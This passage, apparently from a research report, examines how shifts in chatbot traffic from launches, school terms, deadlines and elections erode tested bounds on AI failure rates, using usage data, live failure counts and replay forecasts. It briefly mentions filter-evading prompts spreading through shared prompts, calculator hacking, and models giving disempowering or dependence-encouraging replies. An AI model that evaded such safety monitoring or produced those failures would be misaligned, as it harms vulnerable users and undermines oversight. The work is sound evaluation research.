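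The public data are too coarse for most of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the worldwide share of each broad topic for every month up to September 2026. Sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points for a share of this size, so an outsider can estimate a jump quite precisely. But the first Signals release had no table of topics by plan, or by country and month, and it didn't divide multimedia into its three parts.

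OpenAI has since published multimedia shares by country for the second quarter of 2026. These figures don't show change over time, and Brazil's share may have been above 10% before Images 2.0 came out. Images 2.0 improved text in non-Latin scripts, among other things, but that can't explain high use in Brazil or Colombia, where most people write in the Latin alphabet. It could have mattered more in India, where many people use other scripts. The Free Press Journal's *India tops ChatGPT Images usage* reports that people there made more than a billion images in under a month, but a country that size can produce a very large count even if its share is ordinary.

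### New people or new habits

The launch in spring 2025 also brought in many new users. Pandey's *The AI Ghibli effect propels ChatGPT usage and revenue* reports, using estimates from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, that downloads of the ChatGPT app rose 216% and weekly users rose 27% in the week of March 31. If all the extra users were newcomers, they made up 21% of that week's users. For them alone to lift multimedia from 2% to 7% of all messages, about a quarter of their own messages would have had to be multimedia. That's quite possible for people who had just signed up to make a cartoon of themselves, so we can't tell from the totals whether existing users changed their habits.

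The fall in technical help's share explains much less of the rise in multimedia's share. Even if the whole fall came from people taking technical requests to other products, multimedia's share would have risen only from 2% to about 2.2%.

Images 2.0 attracted far fewer newcomers. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India* describes limited growth overall and sharp spikes in a few emerging markets. App downloads rose 11% in the launch week, and daily users rose about 1%. LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* reports that nearly 60% of the image tool's daily users were "new log-ins". Most of these people probably already used ChatGPT and were trying the image tool for the first time. If they had all been new to ChatGPT and had raised its daily users by 1%, the image tool's entire audience would have been under 2% of ChatGPT's, which seems unlikely.

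Dated histories from the same people would show whether existing users took up image generation after the 2025 launch. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories, which contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They studied other changes, finding for instance that the share of conversations in which people mainly express feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between a user's first three active months and last three. Anyone with access to the conversations could count image requests in the same way, using only accounts that existed before March 2025. The result wouldn't give a worldwide share, because the participants do paid online tasks and two thirds are men.

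### Why a launch is worse for a bound than gradual drift

Multimedia's share grew by a factor of 3.5. If failure rates within each category had stayed constant, then by Bishop and Povyakalo's rule a failure-rate bound of 1 in 10,000 would have become at worst 3.5 in 10,000. But constant rates can't be assumed here, because the launch replaced the image generator and allowed requests that had been impossible before.

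Editing uploaded photographs is the clearest example of a new use. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* reports that people seem to upload their own pictures for improvement more often than they ask for entirely new ones. A test of DALL·E 3 contains no such edits. The photographs may also show a neighbour or a classmate who never agreed to the editing. If these edits make up 1% of traffic, they raise the worst-case bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

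How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. An image request gives the model little opportunity for calculator hacking, so a bound on that failure may still mostly hold after the launch. A bound on sexual content no longer holds, and the developer can't fix it just by adding prompts. A grader that reads text can't judge a picture, so the developer also has to write a new criterion and check a new grader against human judgments.

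The developer also can't replay old traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, because that traffic predates the feature. Some people will have asked for images anyway and been refused. Their requests are a useful hint of later uses, but they probably underrepresent the ones that spread once people see each other's results.

A launch also leaves less time to react than a gradual change does. Text generation took six months to double its share of Copilot's traffic, while the Ghibli craze peaked within weeks. A test scheduled for the following quarter would have missed it. The study that showed the spike came out in September 2025, so outsiders had to wait even longer.

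Unlike most drift, a launch happens on a date the developer chooses, so the developer can give the feature to a small group first and test on that group's requests. If 1% of users had produced 1% of the eventual 180 million multimedia messages a day, they would have sent 30,000 in under half an hour, enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate for the new use. However, early users may ask for different things from the people who arrive during a craze, and any failures in the trial affect real people.

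### What OpenAI tested for the image releases

OpenAI has published separate safety documents for its main image releases. The 2025 addendum covers the "marginal risks" that the new generator adds to those of earlier systems, including the transformation of uploaded images (OpenAI, 2025). This is a sensible way to direct new testing, but it means the evidence on other risks dates from the older tests.

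OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system that can search the web and make several images from one prompt. Its safety measures build on those of Images 1.5 and check the user's request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Each extra image is another chance to break the rules, like an extra step in an agent's session, so a test of single images would set the upper bound on the violation rate too low for requests that produce several.

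OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers more new uses, including shareable prompts and images generated from sketches. Shared prompts could matter a great deal for safety, because a prompt that gets past the filters once can reach thousands of people who would not have thought of it themselves. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a separate card for the next version, Images 2.6.

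OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to make the system break its rules, and warns that the results don't represent how often such prompts occur in real traffic. The results measure how well the safeguards work under attack, but the failure rate in real traffic also depends on how common these prompts are. Suppose the safeguards miss 5% of them. If 1 request in 10,000 is such a prompt, there will be 5 failures per million requests. If a new trend raises the proportion to 1 in 100, the same safeguards will allow 500 failures per million.

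The missing number has to come from live use, so a card published on launch day, like the one for Images 2.0, can't include it. The Signals tables don't provide it either, because they sort messages by topic, so a birthday portrait and a forged receipt both count as multimedia.

Usage figures for other launches are even less informative about safety. On Poe, an app that offers models from many companies, reasoning models grew from 2% to 10% of messages in five months, according to eMarketer's *Google and OpenAI dominate AI model race while Anthropic and DeepSeek stall*. As on OpenRouter, where the same change occurred, people could have switched models without asking for anything new.

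## School terms, weekends and tax deadlines: changes that come back

Some changes in traffic repeat on a daily, weekly or yearly cycle. People ask an assistant for recipes before dinner, help with business emails on weekdays and help with homework during school terms. A test run at one point in a cycle gives a bound that may not hold at other points, and comparing only two points can lead to mistaking a seasonal change for a lasting one.

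### Hours and weekdays

Continuous sampling let Anthropic measure daily and hourly cycles for the first time in its June 2026 report. Personal use made up about 35% of chats and Cowork sessions on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That gap is about twice the seven-point rise in personal use on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, so comparing a Wednesday in one month with a Saturday in another could easily show a false trend. Anthropic's earlier samples avoid this problem because each covers a full week.

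At weekends people asked less for marketing copy and slide decks, and more for emotional support, medical answers and investment advice. If a developer tested only on weekday prompts, the bound could grow by a factor of about 1.4 on a Saturday (50% divided by 35%) under Bishop and Povyakalo's rule. The factor could be larger if medical questions grow faster at weekends than personal use as a whole. Claude Code's weekend traffic also included less work on data storage and more on games, trading programs and AI agents.

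Within a day, recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Requests for news peaked at 7 a.m. and requests for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. These are local times, and time zones spread the peaks out, so worldwide traffic varies less from hour to hour than the figures suggest. The same kind of request may also carry more risk at some hours. Someone who asks for help with sleep at 5 a.m. could be in a worse state than someone who asks at noon, and a careless answer could do more damage.

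Microsoft's Copilot has similar cycles. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. In August, programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Religion and philosophy rose in rank during the night, and relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. The researchers published only the rank of each topic, which can't be used to calculate how far a bound has moved. A topic already ranked first can double its share without changing rank, and a topic with a share close to those of several others can jump several places after a tiny change.

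### The school year

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. If the actual numbers are close to those figures, messages dropped by about 60%. The drop from an ordinary school week to a summer week is smaller, because the first figure is from the peak. Activity also rose on Sunday evenings.

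Exams produce sharper peaks. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a chatbot for a university physics course that received 19 requests on September 8, 2024, 57 on a day around September 20, and 92 on September 26, the day of the first exam. The numbers are tiny, but the example shows that a category can change in content as well as size. The course had reached quantum mechanics by the second peak, so "physics homework" covered different material than it had two weeks earlier.

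### The supposed summer slump of 2025

In August 2025, Futurism reported that overall ChatGPT use had collapsed when schools closed. Its evidence was OpenRouter's daily token counts for OpenAI's models, which peaked at 97.4 billion on May 27. The average fell 54%, from 79.6 billion a day in May to 36.7 billion in June. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) also presented these figures as ChatGPT usage. TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* then reported a rebound to 78.3 billion on September 18.

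These counts exclude messages sent through ChatGPT's website or app, which don't pass through OpenRouter. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day that summer. If June's 36.7 billion tokens a day had been ChatGPT's traffic, each message would have averaged 15 tokens, or about eleven words for the question and answer together.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who chose to use a router, so its traffic is not a random sample of language model use. OpenRouter also handled far less traffic than OpenAI's API. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues put the average for OpenAI's entire API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, roughly a hundred times OpenRouter's May figure, though API traffic had probably grown since May.

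With totals this small, a few customers could have caused the whole fall. Readers who checked OpenRouter's chart objected online that one model, GPT-4o mini, caused the May peak and had a similar burst in March. That looks more like a large project starting and finishing than like a school calendar. A single account was behind most of May's spike in tool use, but it is unclear whether the same customer was behind the GPT-4o mini traffic.

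The fall also seems too large for school holidays to explain. Holidays could remove 54% of the tokens only if students had been sending at least that share, and even on Claude.ai, a consumer product, coursework made up only 19% of conversations in November 2025. Futurism also pointed to dips at weekends, but office workers take weekends off too, so the dips could come from them. It cited a Rutgers University study of 10,000 prompts in which students' use of ChatGPT followed the academic calendar. The study is good evidence about students, but it doesn't measure their share of ChatGPT's traffic.

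The September rebound is also weak evidence. It compares one busy day with a monthly average, and nearly a quarter of that day's tokens (18.7 billion) came from GPT-5, which was released in August and so was not part of spring traffic.

Students probably used ChatGPT less that summer, since OpenAI's classwork figures show a large drop a year later. Data from 2023 also give some support to a milder version of the claim. PhoneArena's *With school out, mobile and desktop web traffic to ChatGPT's site declined* reports an estimate by Similarweb, a web-analytics company, that visits fell 9.7% worldwide between May and June 2023. Fortune (2023) treated homework as the only possible explanation, but some visitors may have switched to ChatGPT's new iPhone app. Similarweb at least measured ChatGPT's own site, but the drop it found was much smaller than 54%.

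### Separating season from trend

Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Anthropic found that the share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points in countries where term was under way, so the overall fall may partly reflect school holidays rather than students abandoning Claude. About 70% of conversations must have come from countries in term for these falls to average 7 points. If coursework's share would have fallen by 5 points in the other countries even without the holidays, the holidays explain only about 2 of the 7 points.

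Some of the remaining 5 points may be seasonal too. Many students are writing long assignments in November, while in early February some have only just started a new term. The February sample also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought many first-time users. If coursework started at 19% of a country's traffic and students kept sending the same number of requests, other traffic would have had to grow by 44% to lower coursework's share to 14%. That is a lot of growth for three months, but it is possible for a product that was growing so quickly.

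Comparing the same week in different years removes whatever repeats annually. Write a category's share in week t as

yₜ = Tₜ + Sₜ + eₜ,

where T is the slowly changing trend, S is the seasonal part and e is noise. If the seasonal part repeats every 52 weeks, it cancels when we subtract last year's value:

yₜ − yₜ₋₅₂ = (Tₜ − Tₜ₋₅₂) + noise.

Comparing November 2025 with November 2026 would show whether the drop in coursework's share was temporary. If the share is back at 19%, it was temporary, and if it is still 12%, the drop has lasted. Comparing February 2026 with February 2027 would not show this, because the share could be 12% in both months even if it had risen in between.

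This method needs more than a year of data, sorted into the same categories by the same classifier. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found programming much less common in September than in January, and suggested that existing users had broadened their habits while less technical people joined. They may be right, but their data doesn't cover any month twice, so the change could also be partly seasonal.

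OpenAI's Signals series is long enough to compare the same month in different years, but its headline figure for the fall in the share of ChatGPT messages that are about work compares July 2024 with September 2026. Many students are on holiday in July, which raises the share of work messages, and back in class in September, which lowers it. Starting from September 2024 would be fairer because both figures would then come from the same point in the school year.

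### Deadlines and elections

Americans had to file their tax returns by April 15, 2026. On April 14, tax conversations on Claude were eight times as common as on the average day in May. They were about as common on April 15 and dropped sharply the day after. May is probably a quiet month for tax questions, so the rise over the yearly average may be smaller than eightfold.

A deadline like this can spoil a comparison with the same week a year earlier. Fifty-two weeks are 364 days, so the method matches April 15, 2026, with April 16, 2025, when the 2025 rush was already over. An analyst should match ordinary days by weekday and deadlines by date. Easter and Ramadan move by more than a day, so the analyst should compare each with its own dates the year before.

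Elections have known dates too, but they don't come every year. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. If the usual share for elections were 0.5%, the Election Day share would be more than ten times the usual level. Comparing it with the same week in 2025 would make this temporary rise look like lasting drift.

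Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask Claude to help them choose. A model is more likely to fail a safety criterion against steering voters when asked for help choosing than when asked how to register.

ChatGPT's figures from 2024 suggest that election traffic can arrive suddenly. OpenAI reports that roughly 1 million responses directed people to an official voting site in the month before the US election. On Election Day and the day after, around 2 million responses told people who asked about results to check news organisations. Per day, the second kind of response was about 30 times as common as the first. The two kinds answer different questions, so the ratio doesn't measure growth in a single category. Still, a test built from October's prompts would have contained few requests for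 results.

Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for earthquakes, hurricanes or sudden news. This gap is unfortunate because developers can prepare for an election months ahead, while a disaster may unexpectedly send thousands of people to a chatbot for medical or evacuation advice.

### The average year or the worst week

Suppose a category makes up 0.5% of traffic and fails on 1 request in 1,000, while everything else fails on 1 in 100,000. The overall failure rate is

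0.005 × 0.001 + 0.995 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.000015,

or 1.5 in 100,000. On a day when the category's share rises eightfold, to 4%, the rate is

0.04 × 0.001 + 0.96 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. If there are two such days a year, both in the same week, and total traffic is equal every day, the rate depends heavily on the period:

| Period | Category's share of traffic | Failures per 100,000 requests |
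|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 0.52% | 1.5 |
| Week with the two peak days | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| Peak day | 4% | 5.0 |

A bound of 2 in 100,000 would be true for the year and false for the peak week.

If the developer cares about the total number of failures, the yearly average is the right thing to bound, because two bad days barely change the total. The worst period matters more when failures do extra harm by happening close together. At a billion requests a day, this model would go from 15,000 failures on an ordinary day to 50,000 on a peak day, which could overwhelm the people who handle complaints or correct mistakes. An individual user is no worse off at the peak, because a request in the risky category still fails 1 time in 1,000. A developer who tells the public that the failure rate stays below some limit "at all times" is promising a worst-period bound, even if the tests don't support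 one.

Getting such a bound by testing every week separately takes many prompts. With 52 bounds at 95% confidence, two or three could be wrong in a typical year. To be 95% confident in all of them together, each needs a confidence level of about 99.9%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 7. Showing that the failure rate is below 2 in 100,000 each week would then take 350,000 prompts a week without a failure, or about 18 million a year. Showing the same for the yearly average takes only 150,000, spread over the year in proportion to traffic.

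It is much cheaper to bound the failure rate in each category once and then apply the shares from the peak. Say that separate tests put the limit at 2 in 1,000 for the risky category and 2 in 100,000 for the rest. (If each limit has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95%.) On an ordinary day the overall limit is 3 in 100,000. Without separate limits, Bishop and Povyakalo's rule would multiply that by eight for the peak day, giving 24 in 100,000. With them, the developer can calculate

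0.04 × 0.002 + 0.96 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0001,

or 10 in 100,000.

This calculation still assumes that people ask the same kinds of tax question on April 14 as in May, but someone filing on the last evening may have a more complicated return and no time to check the answer. A developer can save a sample of prompts from one year's deadline, update the dates and tax rules, and run them on the new model before the next deadline.

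## Failure rates measured in live use over time

Usage records show how the mix of requests changes, but not how often the model fails. To show that a change in traffic has changed the failure rate, researchers have to count failures in real conversations from at least two dates, then rule out changes in the model, the grader and the way they picked the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published counts from several dates, and some of OpenAI's come close to separating the effect of traffic from the effect of a new model.

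### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the user was harmed. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents are stalking them.

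The study randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one for the three kinds of distortion, on a scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including how vulnerable the user seemed.

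Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

Rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of traffic. Judging by the number of flagged conversations, the overall rate was between 1% and 2%. If five percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, that rate would rise by at least 0.35 points, a relative increase of roughly 20% to 40%.

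The rates of severe cases are uncertain, partly because the check on the classifier covered only 50 conversations, which one person labelled on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But if it wrongly rated just 1 in 150 of the screened conversations as severely distorting the user's beliefs, that would produce about 735 false cases, nearly two thirds of the total. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error that rare. In a separate test, the screening step also missed about 12% of moderate and severe cases.

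### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025, and fewer in November. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025. The share with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August, then fell partway back.

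The classifier and its instructions stayed the same every month, so a change of grader can't explain the rise in the disempowerment rate. A shift in topics explains only part of it. The six riskiest subjects all gained share, but the rate also rose within them. It seems to have risen within software development too, since software's share of rated conversations fell over the year and that share had a correlation of −0.92 with the rate within software. A new model, or a change in who gives ratings, would fit a rise across such different subjects better than a change in topics.

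The correlation between share and rate was +0.92 for mental health. Sharma and colleagues note that this is consistent with people preferring disempowering conversations, but two series that both rise for a year will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

The sharp rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the researchers doubt that the new models fully explain it. The rise in vulnerability also suggests that what users wrote changed. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. The classifier bases that rating on the user's situation, so a new model can raise that share only indirectly, for instance by encouraging people to confide more. Longer conversations could also raise it, because they give people more chances to mention a problem.

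The people who give ratings may have changed too. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple mistakes, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If this was only because complaints became rarer, total ratings would have fallen by about 10%, and the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by about 11%. This seems too little to explain a sharp rise, but vulnerable people could also have started rating more often for other reasons.

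The study is decent evidence that rated conversations became riskier, and that a change in topics wasn't the only cause. It can't show how much riskier Claude's overall traffic became, or how much of the increase came from the model.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of sensitive conversation are in ChatGPT, and how much an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's guidelines. The last column in the table gives the reduction on a separate set of deliberately difficult conversations, calculated from OpenAI's scores for the old and new models.

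| Possible signs of | Users in a week | Messages | Fewer bad replies, live traffic | Fewer bad replies, difficult test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

The user and message columns measure how often people bring these problems to ChatGPT, not how often it fails. OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction in bad replies, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate before or after the update. It gave the shares for only one period, so they don't show whether such conversations were becoming more common. Such conversations would have to make up almost three times their earlier share of messages to bring overall failures per message back to the old level after a 65% reduction, or five times after an 80% reduction.

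The live figures reflect the combined effect of the model update and everything else that changed between the two measurements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3, and the comparison is with the version released on August 15. Between those dates, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The traffic may also have changed, because many students went back to school in those weeks. The safeguards probably improved, since the reductions are large and clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

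Safeguards can also fail as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged this and said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations. In October it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The test was built to provoke failures, so it doesn't give a live failure rate. If safeguards do weaken as conversations get longer, longer conversations would raise the failure rate even if people's problems stayed the same.

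Williams and colleagues provide a partial update for 2026. They found that replies encouraging unhealthy dependence rose from 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, sampled in December and January, to 32.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, sampled in March. The samples contained about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations respectively, so a rise that large is hard to explain by chance. Replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, and unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7, but both changes could easily be due to chance. These figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models and use different criteria from the October post, so the two sets of figures can't be joined into one series. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

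### Replaying recent conversations before a release

The same researchers forecast each new model's failure rates by having it reply to randomly chosen messages from its predecessor's stored conversations, then checked the forecasts against failure rates in live use. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking labelled these replies and, after release, replies from live traffic. Its categories of dishonest conduct were refined versions of those in a December 2025 OpenAI post on evaluations built from production conversations.

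The GPT-5.4 forecast used fairly recent traffic. The stored conversations dated from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026, and the live ones from March 12 to 26, so the stored prompts were 6 to 15 weeks old when they were used to represent current traffic. They came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, company accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

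OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts for three models. The largest errors were around tenfold or more, and replay could not be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The forecasts were most useful when a failure rate changed a lot. Among types of forbidden content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

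For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that it would fail as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed fairly stable. The researchers registered their first predictions on March 6, before the release. After the release, they improved their replay software and registered new predictions on April 20, before looking at the live results.

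Forecasts from much older prompts were less accurate but still somewhat useful. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Age is only one possible reason for the less accurate forecasts, since WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's and its conversations involve few tools.

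### Separating traffic from the model

To isolate the effect of traffic, a researcher can run one fixed model on prompts from different dates and grade all the replies with one fixed grader. Write r(m, d) for the failure rate of model m on prompts from period d. When model B replaces model A and the traffic moves from period 1 to period 2, the total change is

r(B, 2) − r(A, 1) = [r(B, 1) − r(A, 1)] + [r(B, 2) − r(B, 1)].

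The first bracket is the effect of changing the model on the same prompts, and the second is the effect of changing the prompts with the same model. Live monitoring measures only r(A, 1) and r(B, 2), so getting the missing rate, r(B, 1), requires running the new model on the old prompts.

Williams and colleagues have published something close to this and used it for GPT-5.4 to separate errors caused by traffic from errors caused by the test setting. Their appendix also lists replay results for earlier models, in failures per 100,000 replies. These results appear to cover each model on its predecessor's conversations and on its own.

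| Kind of failure | GPT-5.1, Aug–Nov prompts | GPT-5.1, Nov–Dec prompts | GPT-5.2, Nov–Dec prompts | GPT-5.2, Dec–Jan prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 65.0 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 100.3 |
| Harassment | 38.6 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| Hate | 20.2 | 37.9 | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 14.3 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 |

Replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on the same November and December prompts cut the rate of sexual-content failures by a third. GPT-5.2's rate was then 2.7 times as high on the next period's prompts. The live rate also rose, from 53.0 to 88.7. Harassment failures changed much less, while hate failures almost doubled with one change of prompts and halved with the next. If each replay used about 200,000 conversations, the larger differences are too big to be due to chance.

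This is the most direct evidence here that different traffic can change a fixed model's failure rate, but the sets of prompts differ in more than their dates. Each stored conversation includes earlier replies from the model that was live at the time. GPT-5.2 may have been more likely to continue a sexual story it had already gone along with than one GPT-5.1 had refused. Part of the apparent traffic effect may therefore come from the models' earlier replies. Changes to the replay software between runs could also contribute.

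A cleaner test would take all the prompts from one model's time in service. GPT-5 Thinking's sample runs from August 7 to November 11, 2025, so a researcher could replay August and October conversations through one fixed copy of a model. The earlier replies in both months' conversations would then come from GPT-5. The researcher should also keep the standing instructions and tools the same and give the model each conversation's original date, or it may misread a question about "next week".

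The researchers plotted weekly live failure rates for the models before GPT-5.4. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Chance also affects the weekly rates. If the 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations were spread evenly over four weeks, a failure with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about five times a week, and the highest weekly count would often be more than double the lowest.

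A planned comparison therefore needs large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rare failure has become k times as common, at the usual 5% significance level, the first sample needs to contain about

7.8 × (1 + 1/k) / (ln k)²

failures, and the second sample should be the same size. For a doubling, that is about 25 failures. At a starting rate of 10 in 100,000, the researcher needs about 245,000 prompts from each date. Detecting a rise of 50% takes about 800,000. For a common failure, with a rate of 250 in 100,000, about 32,000 prompts from each date are enough to detect the same 50% rise.

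The developer also has to keep the prompts. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations because the ordinary ones were no longer available. A developer who wants to make this comparison later could save a random, de-identified sample each month, with users' permission, before deleting the rest.

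## What the cases share, and how long a bound lasts

The replays of GPT-5.2 show that new prompts can change a fixed model's failure rate. For most of the other cases, only category shares are public. We can't calculate the new failure rate from these shares, but they help us set an upper limit on how far it has risen, and from that limit we can estimate how long a bound lasts.

| Case | Change | Time | Main cause | Likely to reverse? | Unit |
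|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | Non-work use, 53% to 73% | 12 months | Mostly change within existing cohorts | No, though it has slowed | Messages |
| Copilot | Looking up facts, 62% to 49% | 6 months | New users | Unlikely | Conversations |
| Claude.ai | Personal use, 35% to 42% | 3 months | Casual newcomers and school holidays | Partly | Conversations |
| OpenRouter | Agentic keys, 8% to 76% | 12 months | Agent programs | Only if large programs leave | Tokens |
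| ChatGPT images | Multimedia, 2% to 7% | 12 months, with a spike within weeks | New feature | The spike did, the rest did not | Messages |
| Tax questions to Claude | Eight times the average day in May | Days | Filing deadline | Yes, within days | Conversations |

These changes are hard to rank by speed because they are measured in different units. OpenRouter's token shares, in particular, can exaggerate the growth in agents' share of requests. The three chat assistants are easier to compare, and in each, the category in the table gained or lost about two percentage points a month. That similarity may be partly luck, since it depends on how broadly each company defined its categories.

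The more abrupt changes came from agent software, a product launch and a tax deadline. The tax deadline passes, so a bound that fails on April 14 may hold again by the end of the week without new tests, whereas ChatGPT's shift away from work has no set end date.

### The limit that needs no assumptions

Take the set of all requests on which the model fails. When traffic changes, the share of requests in this set can rise by no more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new traffic, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of requests. If r is the old failure rate, r′ the new one and V the distance, then

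r′ ≤ r + V.

The same limit holds if the model fails on a given request only some of the time. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a looser version for classifiers applied to data unlike their training data. That version adds twice the distance, plus a term for changes in the correct answers. The term is zero here as long as the safety criterion stays the same.

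Category shares give a minimum for the distance, equal to the total share lost by the categories that shrank. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot figures, looking up facts lost 13.2 percentage points in six months and reaching websites lost 3.6, so the distance was at least 0.17. Using finer categories could raise this minimum but not lower it. ChatGPT's shift away from work gives a distance of at least 0.20 in a year, and the rise in personal use that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai gives at least 0.07 in three months.

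By this reasoning, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on Copilot's failure rate would have risen to about 1 in 6 after six months. A distance of only 0.0001 is enough to double that bound, and if the shares moved steadily, all three products passed that distance within five hours.

The limit is correct but far too pessimistic. The model would reach it only if it failed on every new request and had never failed on the requests that disappeared. Copilot would have had to fail every time one of the extra users asked for a draft email, and people would have noticed.

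Ben-David and colleagues also find the distance too strict, because it covers every possible set of requests, and say that nobody can estimate it accurately from samples. They replace it with a distance that covers only the sets on which a classifier of limited complexity could go wrong. This distance can help with ordinary classification errors, but not with failures this rare. Even with a million prompts from each period and a very simple family of classifiers, their formula adds about 0.02 for sampling error, more than two hundred times a bound of 1 in 10,000.

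### When no request becomes more than M times as common

A more useful limit depends on how much more common any kind of request has become. If no kind is more than M times as common as before, the requests that cause failures can't be either, so

r′ ≤ Mr.

If M is 2, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 2 in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule has the same form but uses broad categories, which requires assuming that the failure rate within each category stays constant. Here M covers every distinct kind of request, so that assumption is unnecessary if the model is fixed.

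One unusual kind of request can make M enormous, which is a reason to use an average instead of a maximum. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) derive a range of limits in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, each based on a different way of averaging the ratio of each request's new probability to its old one. The M-fold limit is the extreme case, which uses only the largest ratio.

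The averages give little protection against rare failures. Suppose the average ratio, weighted by the new traffic, is only 1.1. Under the corresponding limit, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could still rise to about 1 in 95. Mansour and colleagues also construct a case that comes within about a factor of three of this limit. In their case, the requests that cause failures become 32 times as common, and all other requests become slightly less common. The average ratio stays below 1.1, so traffic looks almost unchanged on average, but the model now fails on about 1 request in 320.

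Nobody can measure M for every kind of request, so in practice a developer has to use categories and assume that failure rates within them are steady. If a category grows by the same percentage each month and reaches M times its original share after t months, the worst-case bound doubles after

t × ln 2 / ln M

months.

| Traffic | Fast-growing category | Growth in share | Time for the bound to double |
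|---|---|---|---|
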